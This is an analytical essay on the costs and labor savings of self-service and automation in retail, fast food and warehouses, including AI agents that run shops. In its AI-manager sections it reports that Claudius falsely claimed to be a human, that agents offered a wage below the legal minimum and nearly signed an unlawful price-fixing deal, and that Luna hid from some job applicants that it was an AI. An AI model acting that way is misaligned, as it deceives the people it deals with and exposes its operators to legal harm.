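Gas stations provide some of the most careful evidence on shifting work to customers. The share of American stations with some self-service pumps rose from 8 percent in 1972 to 80 percent in 1997. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) estimated how much labor this saved.

They had to work around a gap in the data. The US census of retailers records how many people a station employs, but not how many of them pump gasoline and how many fix cars or sell snacks. The economists therefore assumed that every station needs some other staff however little gasoline it sells, plus attendants in proportion to the gallons:

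employees = other staff + a × full-service gallons + b × self-service gallons

Here *a* is the attendant labor needed per gallon with full service and *b* is the labor needed with self-service, so b / a is the share of the attendants' work that remains after a switch to self-service. The economists estimated both from census records for 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992, using a sample of about a third of all stations. Their preferred version compares each station with itself over time and adjusts for the state, the year, and whether the station has a repair shop or convenience store. Many stations rounded their sales figures, which makes the estimates less accurate, so the economists also used the number of pumps of each kind to correct for this.

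In the preferred estimate, a gas station that sold 700,000 gallons a year needed four attendants with full service and three with self-service. Other estimates of the reduction range from a sixth to a half of the attendants. Stations chose when to switch, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment, but it seems safe to conclude that self-service removed only some of the attendants. Somebody still had to watch the pumps and take the money, since few stations had card readers at the pump in those years.

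Drivers took over the fourth attendant's work, and productivity statistics that count only employees leave out their labor. Drivers got a lower price in return. After Oregon lifted its ban on self-service in rural counties in 2018, gasoline there became about 4.4 cents a gallon cheaper, according to an analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

### Self-checkout

In a supermarket, the customer takes over scanning, paying and bagging, while one employee watches a group of machines, checks ages and clears errors. Suppose a $40 basket takes a cashier two minutes and a customer three, and one attendant looks after six machines. At $25 an hour, the labor costs:

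cashier: 2 minutes × $25 / 60 = $0.83

attendant: (3 minutes / 6 machines) × $25 / 60 = $0.21

The store saves 62 cents, or about 1.6 percent of the sale. If only two of the machines are busy, the attendant's cost per sale rises to 63 cents and the saving falls to about 21 cents.

American retailers lose roughly that same share of sales to theft, damage and mistakes. The average was 1.6 percent in the National Retail Federation's survey for 2022. So in this example, self-checkout stops saving money if it doubles the losses on the baskets that go through it. Some customers deliberately skip an item or enter avocados as onions, and others miss a barcode by accident. Retailers that the criminologist Adrian Beck surveyed in 2022 attributed as much as 23 percent of their unexplained losses to self-checkout.

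Several chains have cut back on self-checkout. Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, removed the machines from nearly all its shops in 2023. In 2024 Target limited them to ten items in most of its stores, and Dollar General removed them from about 12,000. Dollar General's shops often have only two or three people working, so nobody can watch the machines while the shelves need filling. Target's limit makes sense because customers with fewer items have fewer to miss when scanning and finish sooner. Most big supermarkets have kept self-checkout, probably because their machines get enough use to justify the cost of an attendant.

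### Amazon's shops without a checkout

Amazon opened its first Go store to the public in Seattle in 2018. Its system, Just Walk Out, adds up the bill while the customer shops. The customer identifies a payment method at the entrance, for example by tapping a card. Ceiling cameras follow each person, and shelf sensors detect the change in weight when someone picks up a sandwich. Software combines the camera and sensor data to identify who took what. If the customer puts the sandwich back, the software takes it off the bill. The customer is charged after leaving.

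Just Walk Out has trouble with situations a cashier never has to think about, such as two friends reaching for the same shelf, a child picking up a yogurt, or a customer leaving a drink among the bread. In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 Just Walk Out sales in 2022, against an internal target of 50, and that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said the workers mostly labeled video to improve the software, and checked only a small minority of visits in which the software couldn't determine the bill.

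The two accounts imply very different labor savings. If a review takes three minutes and a cashier takes two minutes per customer, 700 reviews take 35 hours, while cashiers would serve all 1,000 customers in about 33. Fifty reviews would take two and a half hours. The reviewers may also earn much less than a cashier in Seattle, as the remote operators in Manila do. Amazon has not published its review rate, so outsiders can't tell how close the system came to removing the work.

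Also in April 2024, Amazon said it would remove Just Walk Out from its Fresh supermarkets and use carts that scan goods as customers add them, a form of self-checkout. In January 2026 it announced that it would close both its Go and Fresh chains as part of a retreat from a costly venture into physical grocery stores (Parrish, 2026, *Amazon Fresh grocery stores closing, including 2 on LI*). The last 57 Fresh stores closed that year (Parrish, 2026, *Former Amazon Fresh supermarket on Long Island to become Whole Foods*). The Fresh closures are poor evidence about the cameras, since the supermarkets had already stopped using them. The Go closures are stronger evidence, though a small city shop can fail for many reasons.

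Amazon now sells the system to other companies, which use it in several hundred small shops in stadiums, airports, hospitals, universities and similar places. A stadium kiosk sells a few products to a crowd that arrives all at once and wants to get back to its seats. The system lets the owner sell to people who would have been put off by a line, without hiring cashiers for a twenty-minute rush. A supermarket sells thousands of products, including loose fruit, and a family may shop there for most of an hour, so the cameras must track far more for each sale.

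### Kiosks and the kitchen behind them

McDonald's has installed more than 130,000 ordering kiosks worldwide since 2015, according to *Emerging Experiences* (2025), a study by Intouch Insight, which sends paid "mystery shoppers" to restaurants. Kiosks save cashiers' time by letting customers order and pay themselves, but restaurants may gain more from bigger orders. The screen can offer a larger drink every time, and customers may feel less hurried by the line. The burger chain Shake Shack has told investors that kiosk orders come to nearly 10 percent more than counter orders. On a $10 order, that adds about a dollar, or perhaps 70 cents after ingredients, compared with 42 cents for a minute of a cashier's time.

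Intouch Insight also repeats claims that kiosks raised sales by 11 percent at McDonald's and 11.5 percent over two years at Panera, a bakery-café chain. Neither figure has a comparison group, and prices also rose in those years.

The kitchen has to make any extra food that customers order at kiosks. In January 2025, Intouch Insight's shoppers ordered from kiosks at McDonald's, Shake Shack and Panera, 40 times at each. They waited 31 seconds to start ordering, a minute less than shoppers who went to a counter. They then waited 8 minutes and 4 seconds for their food, compared with 5 minutes and 33 seconds at the counter, and the whole visit took over two minutes longer. The counter figures come from a different mix of ten chains, and Panera and Shake Shack may just have slower kitchens than most. But some delay is to be expected, because a cashier who takes one order a minute limits how fast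 orders reach the kitchen, while four kiosks can send four orders at once. Customers then wait at the pickup shelf instead of the register. To shorten that wait, a restaurant has to move the former cashier to preparing food or bagging.

Customers who ordered on an app at Wingstop, a chicken wing chain, spent about three and a half minutes in the shop, half as long as those who ordered at the counter. That time excludes the ordering and much of the cooking, which happened before they walked in.

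### A voice at the drive-through

At a drive-through with voice ordering, a microphone picks up the driver's speech, and software matches it to menu items, reads the order back and sends it to the kitchen. Employees on headsets can usually hear the exchange and interrupt.

McDonald's tested automated order-taking with IBM in more than 100 American restaurants and ended the test in 2024, after customers had posted videos of botched orders. *Who's taking your fast-food order?* (Sataua, 2026) describes the company's second attempt, a voice agent called Archy that takes orders in English and Spanish. Archy is part of a larger system, ArchIQ, which also tracks stock and checks bags before they leave the window. McDonald's will start introducing it in American restaurants in 2027, according to *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (PYMNTS, 2026).

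Other chains have gone further. Taco Bell had voice ordering in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states by July 2026, according to Revell's *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (2026). Bojangles, a fried chicken chain in the American South, has it at nearly 500. QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026) gives the company's figures of more than a million orders a week and a 98 percent success rate, but does not define success. The burger chain Checkers & Rally's takes 1.1 million orders a month this way. Its crews step in half as often as in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026), but the actual rate is unpublished, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

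The best outside check on voice AI ordering comes from Intouch Insight, whose shoppers placed 40 voice orders at each of three chains in January 2025. Employees stepped in on 26 of the 120 orders. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* identifies which chain had which rate of employee takeovers.

| | Bojangles | Taco Bell | Wendy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee stepped in | 3% | 30% | 33% |
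| The customer got the right order | 78% | 93% | 80% |
| Shopper found it "easy and smooth" | 67% | 57% | 23% |

The Next Web cited the 3 percent takeover rate at Bojangles as evidence that Hi Auto's system there is more mature than its rivals. It left out order accuracy, where Bojangles came last. When a system rarely hands over to a person, its mistakes may go uncaught. Taco Bell had ten times as many takeovers and the fewest wrong orders, perhaps because its staff were listening. With only 40 visits per chain, the differences in accuracy are uncertain, and the kitchen causes some of the errors, but a buyer needs to know both the takeover rate and the accuracy.

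In about two thirds of the wrong orders, the AI had failed to handle a change to an item, such as a missing topping. Some failures were odder, as when one shopper found five salads on the order and had to speak up until an employee confirmed that one of each item was enough.

Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) repeated the test in June and July 2026, this time at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI.

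| Who took the order | Visits |
|---|---|
| AI, from start to finish | 77 |
| AI for part of it | 15 |
| No AI | 28 |

Employees took over in about 16 percent of the orders that the AI began. Restaurants apparently switch the AI off sometimes, since 28 visits involved none. PYMNTS cites the trade magazine QSR, which reported that AI completed only 40 percent of orders without an employee's intervention, double the rate of the year before. That is much lower than the roughly 84 percent in Intouch Insight's counts. QSR may have counted any time an employee spoke as an intervention, even just to confirm an order, in which case the two figures aren't comparable.

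Intouch Insight also reported that accuracy at the AI locations rose from 82.5 percent in 2025 to 90.8 percent, slightly above the 89.3 percent across all 13 chains in the main study. The 90.8 percent corresponds to 109 correct orders out of 120, so it appears to include the 28 that the AI had no part in. It also has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The AI has probably improved, and it is roughly as accurate as people, but the study can't show that it is better. The visits took 5 minutes and 14 seconds, one second less than at the same chains' other drive-throughs, and nearly three in ten shoppers had to repeat part of their order.

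### Whether anyone can take off the headset

A Bojangles drive-through handles about 2,000 voice orders a week. At a takeover rate of 16 percent, 320 of them would need help, or about 46 a day, and an employee would have to keep a headset on. If the rate were 2 percent, a manager could deal with the 40 a week between other jobs.

Taco Bell employees monitored nearly every AI drive-through order in 2025, according to McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025), and one customer wondered why the restaurant used the AI at all. Still, listening is easier than talking, and an employee who only listens can fill drinks at the same time. Taco Bell now says that employees at its AI drive-throughs quit less often (PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026)), which would reduce hiring and training. This is plausible, but the restaurants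 that received the system first may already have been better run. Keith Spencer, a career expert whom Sataua interviewed, warned that fewer tasks may not mean less work.

Chick-fil-A has decided not to use voice AI at its drive-through speakers. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, says that hospitality depends on a person taking the order, and its employees often walk along the line of cars with tablets. The chain had the slowest drive-through in Intouch Insight's 2026 study, at 7 minutes and 6 seconds, yet 98 percent of its shoppers were satisfied, second only to Starbucks. Drivers evidently want more than fast ordering, though the food may be part of why they accept the wait.

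### The hours that ordering and payment take up

Job statistics give a rough limit on how much grocery store work self-checkout can remove. Cashiers hold between a quarter and a third of grocery store jobs, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys. They also bag groceries, tidy up and answer questions, so checkout itself probably takes less than a quarter of all hours. If self-checkout saves half of those hours, after subtracting attendants' hours, it removes about a tenth of the store's work.

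For fast food the statistics don't help, because the bureau puts people who take orders and people who assemble food into one occupation. A count of minutes gives a rough answer. Take a busy restaurant that sells $4 million of food a year at $11 an order, spends 30 percent of its sales on labor, and needs one minute of an employee's time to take each order and payment:

$4,000,000 / $11 / 52 weeks = about 7,000 orders a week

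7,000 orders × 1 minute = about 117 hours a week

$4,000,000 × 30% / $25 per hour / 52 weeks = about 920 hours of labor a week

Ordering and payment then take up about 13 percent of the hours. Including time spent waiting for the next customer could raise the share toward 20 percent, and software removes some of that waiting too, as self-service pumps did. Kiosks and phone apps already do part of this work in many restaurants, so a voice system would save fewer hours there.

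McDonald's says its new system will free at least 50 hours per restaurant each week, a little over 5 percent of all hours in the example. This is a company forecast, but it is believable because drivers still pay at the window. At $25 an hour, the 50 hours are worth $65,000 a year, or 1.6 percent of sales, if the restaurant schedules fewer hours. It may not cut any, since McDonald's talks of employees spending more time with customers. Sweetgreen says its bowl-making machine saves more than four times as large a share of sales, but that machine takes over the assembly and needs a kitchen designed around it.

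Larger orders offset some of the labor that kiosks save. If kiosks made every order 10 percent larger, and kitchen work made up 60 percent of labor hours and grew in proportion, the restaurant would need 6 percent more labor. That is nearly half of what it could save if staff took no orders at all, though the owner would still benefit from the extra sales.

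## AI that directs human hands

Software can also make the decisions, such as what to stock, who works where and what to do next, while people do all the handling. Warehouse pickers, for example, have long followed lists generated by software. Language models can take on more of this work, such as interviewing job applicants, bargaining with suppliers and answering complaints. An AI that could do all of this well could run a shop or a warehouse without a robot, by hiring people and telling them what to do.

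### A shopkeeper in an office

In the spring of 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, supplied the setup. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and answered customers over the office chat system. When it decided to restock, it sent a message and an Andon Labs employee came to fill the shelves.

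The shop lost money. Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what they cost. It turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and they talked it into repeated discounts. For about a day it also claimed to be a person who would make deliveries in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and newer models could fix many of the failures.

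Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that partly supports that. Newer models ran the shop, and Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still needed a person to pay for purchases. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic credits much of the improvement to making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots.

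Some of the remaining errors could have broken the law. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, a type of deal the United States banned in 1958. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge. Each time, an employee stepped in. Anthropic's employees were trying to trip the system up, which ordinary shoppers rarely do, but a real shop couldn't keep out the few who try. When Wall Street Journal reporters got their own machine, they talked it into giving away its entire stock.

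### Luna and the clerks

Andon Labs then signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Luna set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural, and chose the stock, which includes books, candles and games.

Luna also posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time clerks. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna didn't tell some applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, Andon Market says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks a human "Board" when it gets stuck.

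The clerks do the physical work and use their own judgment about Luna's instructions. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article in which a clerk named Felix says he sometimes ignores a request to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Felix still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off.

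Other mistakes cost money. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions scheduling errors and large unnecessary orders in the first two weeks. A reporter from SFGate, a local news site, visited in September and found no other customers. Felix was standing at the counter, but the reporter had to buy a soda by telling Luna about it over a telephone handset.

By then the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. The $40,000 drop may understate the loss. Two full-time clerks at $25 an hour would cost about $43,000 over five months, before rent, so Andon Labs probably pays some of the bills separately. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on December 2, shows a screen in the shop displaying $26,247.21. If that is the remaining balance, the shop is losing money faster than before, but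 it could also be total sales. The screen also lists the model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is much newer than the one that opened the shop, so the early mistakes are a poor guide to how Luna works now.

In August Luna recommended dismissing a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing more until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

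Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing. Andon Labs does have a product to market, as it opened its software for running businesses to outside users in September. But a company advertising its software would normally hide a $40,000 loss, and the shop displays its sales on monitors. The experiment's bigger weakness is that nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison, and many new boutiques lose money too.

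### Moving warehouse workers every three minutes

Amazon's software directs far more people but makes much narrower decisions. In 2026 Amazon was testing a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing, which rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) summarizes internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, that projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year.

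That works out to about $28 an hour, a believable cost given that Fortune (2025) put the workers' average pay at more than $23. The hours equal about 3,500 full-time jobs, or roughly a quarter of a percent of Amazon's 1.5 million employees. Amazon called the numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

Some managers ignored the tool or asked engineers to switch it off. They complained that it cut staff after a brief slowdown and pulled people away from urgent work. Walking time partly explains these complaints. If a new station is three minutes away, the round trip takes six minutes, so moving a worker makes sense only if they would otherwise be idle for longer than that. A tool that checks every three minutes will detect many shorter lulls.

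Amazon's planners concluded instead that the overrides were the problem. One document said that "hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). Another argued that Amazon couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. The planners have a point, because when a manager rejects a recommendation, nobody learns what it would have done. But Amazon could measure the accuracy by enforcing recommendations only on randomly chosen shifts, with an exception for safety, and comparing the results with those of other shifts. The managers may also have overridden the algorithm to protect their own targets, since some sites hid extra hours by altering time records, according to 凤凰网.

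Amazon told Business Insider that the report's premise was wrong. The company said that it was testing the tools at a few American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that some quotations came from an early planning document.

Project Eluna, another Amazon system, advises managers when they type a question, such as where to move people to avoid a bottleneck. It bases its recommendations on past and live data about the building. Greenawalt described plans to pilot it first in Tennessee during the 2025 holiday season, starting with package sorting. Managers can easily reject such advice, but busy ones may never ask for it.

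### Assistants for restaurant crews

Restaurant chains use similar software to answer questions and pass on alerts. In 2025 Starbucks began testing Green Dot Assist, which baristas can ask about recipes or a faulty machine. In February 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a voice assistant in employees' headsets. It can explain how to assemble a burger or clean a machine, and it alerts managers when an item runs out. It also detects whether employees say words such as "please" and "thank you", a feature Burger King describes as a coaching aid.

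The savings from answering questions are probably small. If a crew asks 30 questions a day and each answer saves a minute, the restaurant saves half an hour of labor a day, worth $12.50 at $25 an hour. Alerts could be worth more, because an early warning about a broken fryer or an empty bin can prevent lost sales. McDonald's ArchIQ also checks bags for missing items, such as fries, which a worker then adds.

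### Low cost, limited savings

Software that directs workers is cheap to start using because it needs no new machines. Warehouses already have scanners that record where packages and workers are, and restaurants already have headsets. An owner can also end a trial within a day without being left with a half-empty building.

It leaves most of the wage bill in place, however. Suppose a manager who costs $40 an hour supervises ten workers who cost $25 each:

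$40 / ($40 + 10 × $25) = about 14 percent

Software that did all of the manager's work for free would save 14 percent of the wages, but the ten workers would still lift, carry and cook at human speed. It could also reduce the time they spend waiting, but if they wait for 10 percent of a shift, even perfect scheduling could recover at most that 10 percent. A small shop has less to gain because a clerk often does the managing.

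Running the AI also costs money. Luna directs only two or three people and has few customers, so its computing costs are spread over very few sales. The same software would look much more economical if it directed a thousand workers.

### Pace and monitoring

A person on the floor can see that an aisle is wet or that a colleague is limping, but software has only the information it gets from cameras, scanners and workers. It therefore has to monitor people closely to direct them closely. Luna, for example, uses the shop's security cameras. Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon is deploying AI to spy on its workers and bust unions*, uses internal documents obtained by a Canadian labor board to describe how Amazon tracks its warehouse workers, and argues that the company uses this tracking to stop unions from forming. Rosenblum writes for a campaigning outlet, but such tracking can clearly be used for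 more than directing work.

The minutes that better scheduling recovers may be ones workers use to rest. *Pain Points* (2023), from CUED, a research center at the University of Illinois Chicago, surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers and found links between work intensity, monitoring and poor health, though a survey can't show which caused which. Amazon studied the causes of injuries in its own Project Soteria, but the US Senate's health and labor committee (HELP) reported that the company declined to adopt the project's recommendations for reducing them.

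One Amazon manager asked whether the staffing tool took into account that a tall, heavy man is better at some jobs than a small woman of 67. A tool that does not consider workers' bodies may assign someone to a job that will hurt them. Using age, sex or health would require sensitive data and could lead to illegal discrimination. Letting workers decline a job without giving a medical reason avoids much of this problem but loses some efficiency.

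### Unsafe instructions and the power to refuse

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The staff also set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's odd purchases.

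The baristas could turn down a bad idea because they understood the danger and had no reason to fear for their jobs. Andon Labs, not the AI, legally employs the clerks in San Francisco and guarantees their pay, so the company would find it hard to blame the software if an instruction injured someone. Responsibility is less clear in a large company that holds managers accountable for their shifts while pressing them to follow the software.

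Workers' legal right to refuse a task is fairly narrow. In the United States, federal safety rules protect workers who refuse because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, but only if there is no time to get an inspector and they have, where possible, asked the employer to fix the danger. The risk of an exploding egg might qualify, but a pace that wears out a shoulder over two years almost certainly would not.

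### Laws on quotas and algorithmic management

Several American states regulate the pace of warehouse work. Since January 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of their quotas, and has banned quotas that prevent people from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules. Workers can also request their own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have similar laws. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas at two warehouses. Amazon disputed the fine and said it had no fixed quotas.

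A tool that only moves people between stations may fall outside these laws, because it sets where they work, not how fast. But a worker moved four times in a shift could face four different quotas and would need to know them all.

European law focuses more on automated decisions. Under the EU's general data protection law, people can usually contest a decision with serious effects, such as dismissal, if software made it alone. The EU's Platform Work Directive adds human oversight and safety checks for people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. The directive doesn't cover ordinary warehouse or shop employees, but the EU's AI Act does. The Act treats software as high-risk if it monitors workers or assigns tasks based on their behavior or traits. Its main duties for such systems were due to apply in August 2026,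 but the EU agreed to postpone them until December 2027.

In October 2025 California's governor vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have restricted firing and discipline by software alone. The state's privacy regulator has since adopted narrower rules. From January 2027, employers must tell workers when software replaces human judgment in decisions such as assigning work or firing. The rules don't apply if a person reviews the software's output and has the authority to change the decision. Amazon's staffing tool would probably be exempt as long as managers can override it, but might not be under hard enforcement.

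## What the cases show about cost

Most robots and rebuilt workplaces cost a lot up front and little for each task afterwards, unlike software that directs workers. The table compares the main cases, and a dash marks missing information.

| What was bought | Fixed cost | Running cost | Speed against a person | Help people still give | Scale of use | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
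| Digit, a humanoid | $220,000 to buy and set up the next version | $36,000 a year | — | — | About 75 robots | Agility (prices), New Market Pitch (number) |
| Vulcan, Amazon's stowing robot | — | — | 224 items an hour against 243 | One person feeds three stations; about 5% of attempts make extra work | More than 500,000 stows | Amazon |
| Ocado's grid at Kroger | — | About $17 million a year per site in fees | — | People pick many of the groceries | 8 centers built, 3 closed | Kroger and Ocado; fee per site estimated |
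| Symbotic's system at Walmart | About $145 million or more per center | — | 1,800 cases an hour per pair of arms; no human rate | Workers repair or reject damaged cases | Contract covers 42 centers | Symbotic; cost estimated from the contract |
| Stretch, a truck unloader | — | — | 500 to 700 boxes an hour; a person may be faster at first | Workers fix burst boxes and drive it between doors | More than 50 million boxes | Boston Dynamics and DHL |
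| OP1, a packing robot | — | — | Up to 1,000 items a day; no human rate | — | More than 500,000 orders | Ultra |
| TX SCARA, a fridge stocker | — | $50 to $63 a month per store for remote operators | Up to 1,000 drinks a day; no human rate | Operators step in 4% of the time | More than 300 stores | Telexistence and Rest of World; operator cost estimated |
| Infinite Kitchen, a bowl machine | About $500,000 extra per restaurant | — | Up to 500 bowls an hour against 30 to 45 | Staff prepare, load and finish | 32 restaurants | Sweetgreen and Wonder |
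| Flippy, a fryer arm | None up front | About $5,000 a month | Up to twice a cook's output | Staff fill the bins, serve and clean | 14 robots | Miso |
| Voice ordering at drive-throughs | — | — | About the same | Employees took over 16% of the orders AI began | Nearly 900 Taco Bells alone | Intouch Insight and Taco Bell |
| Luna, an AI shop manager | — | More than the shop's sales | — | Clerks do all the handling | One shop | Andon Labs and journalists |

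Outsiders can't rank the cases by cost per task because the published figures are incomplete and nearly all come from companies that make, sell or use the machines. Digit has the clearest prices but no published speed, while Vulcan has detailed performance figures but no published price.

Published cost data for humanoids have the same gaps. In September 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported that no customer had published the price, useful hours, interventions and savings for any one humanoid project. GXO's October announcement that it would use Digit at two more warehouses didn't provide all of these figures either. BMW has released some numbers for Figure's robots at its South Carolina plant. The robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and moved more than 90,000 metal parts, or about 72 an hour. Figure's targets were over 99 percent correct placement and no human resets in a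 shift, but those targets don't show how the robots performed. BMW gave neither the price nor the savings.

虎嗅网 also describes the cost of adapting robots to a workplace. Robotera's robots sorted about 600 parcels an hour in the company's own building, but about 100 when they arrived at a China Post center in Shenzhen, where the light was dim and many parcels were soft bags or odd shapes. Engineers spent half a year collecting data, retraining the models and restarting stuck robots at night. By the end of May 2026, the robots sorted about 1,200 parcels an hour, as many as the fastest human sorters there. Assuming the work took two engineers who each cost $50,000 a year, it added more than $8,000 to the cost of each of the six robots.

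### Why estimates run from $2 to over $35 an hour

Minevich lists three estimates of a robot's hourly cost: $2, $10 to $12, and more than $35. They differ mostly because they include different things.

The $2-an-hour estimate comes from *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the management consultancy Roland Berger. The study projects this figure for robots costing $20,000 to $30,000, the price range the consultancy expects in 2035, but gives no breakdown. The press release, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), describes it as a running cost that robots could reach in the future. Minevich takes it to cover energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. Rojas also includes depreciation, which seems inconsistent with leaving out the purchase, since depreciation is the purchase price spread over time.

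Minevich attributes the estimate of $10 to $12 an hour to JPMorgan. Bloomberg, in a passage that Human Progress reprints, gave the same range for the humanoid GXO was testing in Georgia, based on the robot's price and a working life of about 20,000 hours. That implies a price of $200,000 to $240,000, with little or nothing included for service. Agility now puts the full cost of owning a Digit 5 for five years at $400,000, or $20 an hour over 20,000 hours.

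The estimates above $35 come from early industrial projects, where robots work few hours and people supervise them closely. The estimate for a Digit that is purchased and used for a single shift falls in the same range.

Forecasters also disagree about speed. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to do the work of one person. In August 2025 Morgan Stanley assumed that one humanoid costing $5 an hour could do the work of two people, according to *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans* (2025). The work a person does in an hour would then cost $20 to $24 on JPMorgan's figures and $2.50 on Morgan Stanley's. The difference in assumed speed accounts for a factor of four, which is most of that gap.

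Speed matters just as much for the savings that banks forecast. JPMorgan expects a customer who runs humanoids over several shifts to save about $100,000 a year, according to 中金在线's *摩根大通预计美国人形机器人2030年产量达40万台* (2026). A Digit bought at Agility's prices and run for two shifts would save about $110,000 a year if it worked as fast as a person, but only about $15,000 at half that speed.

The next table starts from $2 and changes one assumption at a time, keeping the earlier changes. The numbers are illustrative, except for the $2 and the price of Digit 5.

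| Assumption | Cost of one human hour's worth of work |
|---|---|
| Running cost only | $2.00 |
| Add a $25,000 robot that works 20,000 hours | $3.25 |
| Change the robot's price to $220,000, including setup | $13.00 |
| Cut its working life to 10,400 hours (one shift for five years) | $23.15 |
| Add six minutes of a $25-an-hour worker's help per robot hour | $25.65 |
| Slow the robot to half human speed | $51.30 |

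The $2 figure leaves out the robot's price. That makes little difference if robots really cost $25,000, but a large one at today's price, so the figure is misleading for anyone buying a robot in 2026. The 1.1-year payback in Agility's investor model calls for the same caution because, according to 虎嗅网, it compares the $200,000 price with a year of replaced labor and leaves out most of the setup and service costs.

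### Break-even volume

An hourly cost says nothing about how much work there is to do. For that, a buyer can split the cost into a part that stays the same all year, such as rent, and a part that each task adds, such as a worker's time:

cost per task = F / n + v

Here F is the yearly fixed cost, n is the number of tasks in a year and v is the variable cost per task. Two options cost the same at the volume V where

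F1 / V + v1 = F2 / V + v2

Multiplying both sides by V and rearranging gives

V = (F1 − F2) / (v2 − v1)

Below V, the option with the lower fixed cost is cheaper. Above it, the option with the lower variable cost is cheaper.

Suppose a warehouse has to move totes from carts to a conveyor. It can pay a worker, rent a humanoid or install a machine that does only this job. The humanoid's fixed cost is the $102,000 a year that Agility charges in rent, plus its $25,000 setup fee spread over five years. All the other numbers are assumptions.

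| | Worker | Rented humanoid | Specialized machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per year (F) | $0 | $107,000 per robot | $250,000 |
| Variable cost per tote (v) | $0.25 | $0.03 | $0.01 |
| Most it can move in a year | — | 624,000 totes per robot | 3.7 million totes |

The worker costs $25 an hour, moves 100 totes an hour and is paid only for the hours the job takes. The humanoid also moves 100 totes an hour and works two 10-hour shifts a day, six days a week. Paying people to pick up what it drops adds 3 cents a tote. The specialized machine costs $1.75 million to install, lasts ten years and needs $75,000 of service a year.

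The humanoid breaks even with the worker at

$107,000 / ($0.25 − $0.03) = about 486,000 totes a year

and the specialized machine does so at

$250,000 / ($0.25 − $0.01) = about 1.04 million totes a year

| Totes per year | Worker | Rented humanoid | Specialized machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.25 | $1.10 | $2.51 |
| 500,000 | $0.25 | $0.24 | $0.51 |
| 3,000,000 | $0.25 | $0.21 | $0.09 |

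One humanoid can't match the specialized machine's volume, so the warehouse has to rent another for every 624,000 totes a year, or five in total at 3 million. The humanoids' fixed cost therefore rises with volume, which removes much of the benefit of scale. In this example, humanoids with some help from workers are the cheapest option between about 500,000 and 1.3 million totes a year. Even a fully occupied humanoid saves only about a fifth of the worker's cost.

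That range disappears if the robot is slow. At half human speed, a humanoid costs 37 cents a tote even when fully occupied, so it is more expensive than the worker at every volume.

### Where each path is cheapest

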